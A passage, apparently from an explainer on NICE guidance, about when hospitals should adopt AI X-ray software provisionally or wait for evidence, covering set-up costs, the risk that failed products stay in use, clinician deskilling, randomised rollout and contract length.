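Provisional use is best in both columns, but for the more doubtful product, adopting without checking is worse than waiting. The case for early use therefore depends on finishing the study and acting on the result, especially when the evidence is weakest.

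Costs that the hospital can't recover can also make waiting the better choice. Experts told the fracture committee that setting up AI could cost a centre between £1,200 and £120,000. If setting up the doubtful product cost the hospital £120,000, provisional use would be worth £274,000 and waiting would be worth £282,000. Waiting would be worth more because the hospital would pay for set-up only if the AI works. This is why NICE wants more confidence in a product's value when early use involves large irreversible costs.

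A failed product may also stay in use. If set-up costs are ignored, using the doubtful product provisionally is better than waiting only if there is at least a 68% chance that the study will finish and that the hospital will stop using the software if it fails. Stopping can be difficult once staff rely on the software. The fracture committee was concerned that clinicians could lose some of their skill, and suggested that they interpret each X-ray before looking at the AI's answer.

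Finishing the research becomes harder as more hospitals adopt the product, because fewer remain for comparison. About half of England's trusts now have AI for chest X-rays, and the government plans to reach the rest by 2029. Choosing at random which of the remaining trusts get it first would allow a fair comparison in the meantime, at little extra cost and without delaying the end of the rollout.

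NICE also advises hospitals to consider the date of its next review when they negotiate contract length. A hospital that signed a two-year contract for fracture software in January 2025 could leave at about the time of the review, but one that signed for five years might have to keep paying for three years after a negative decision.
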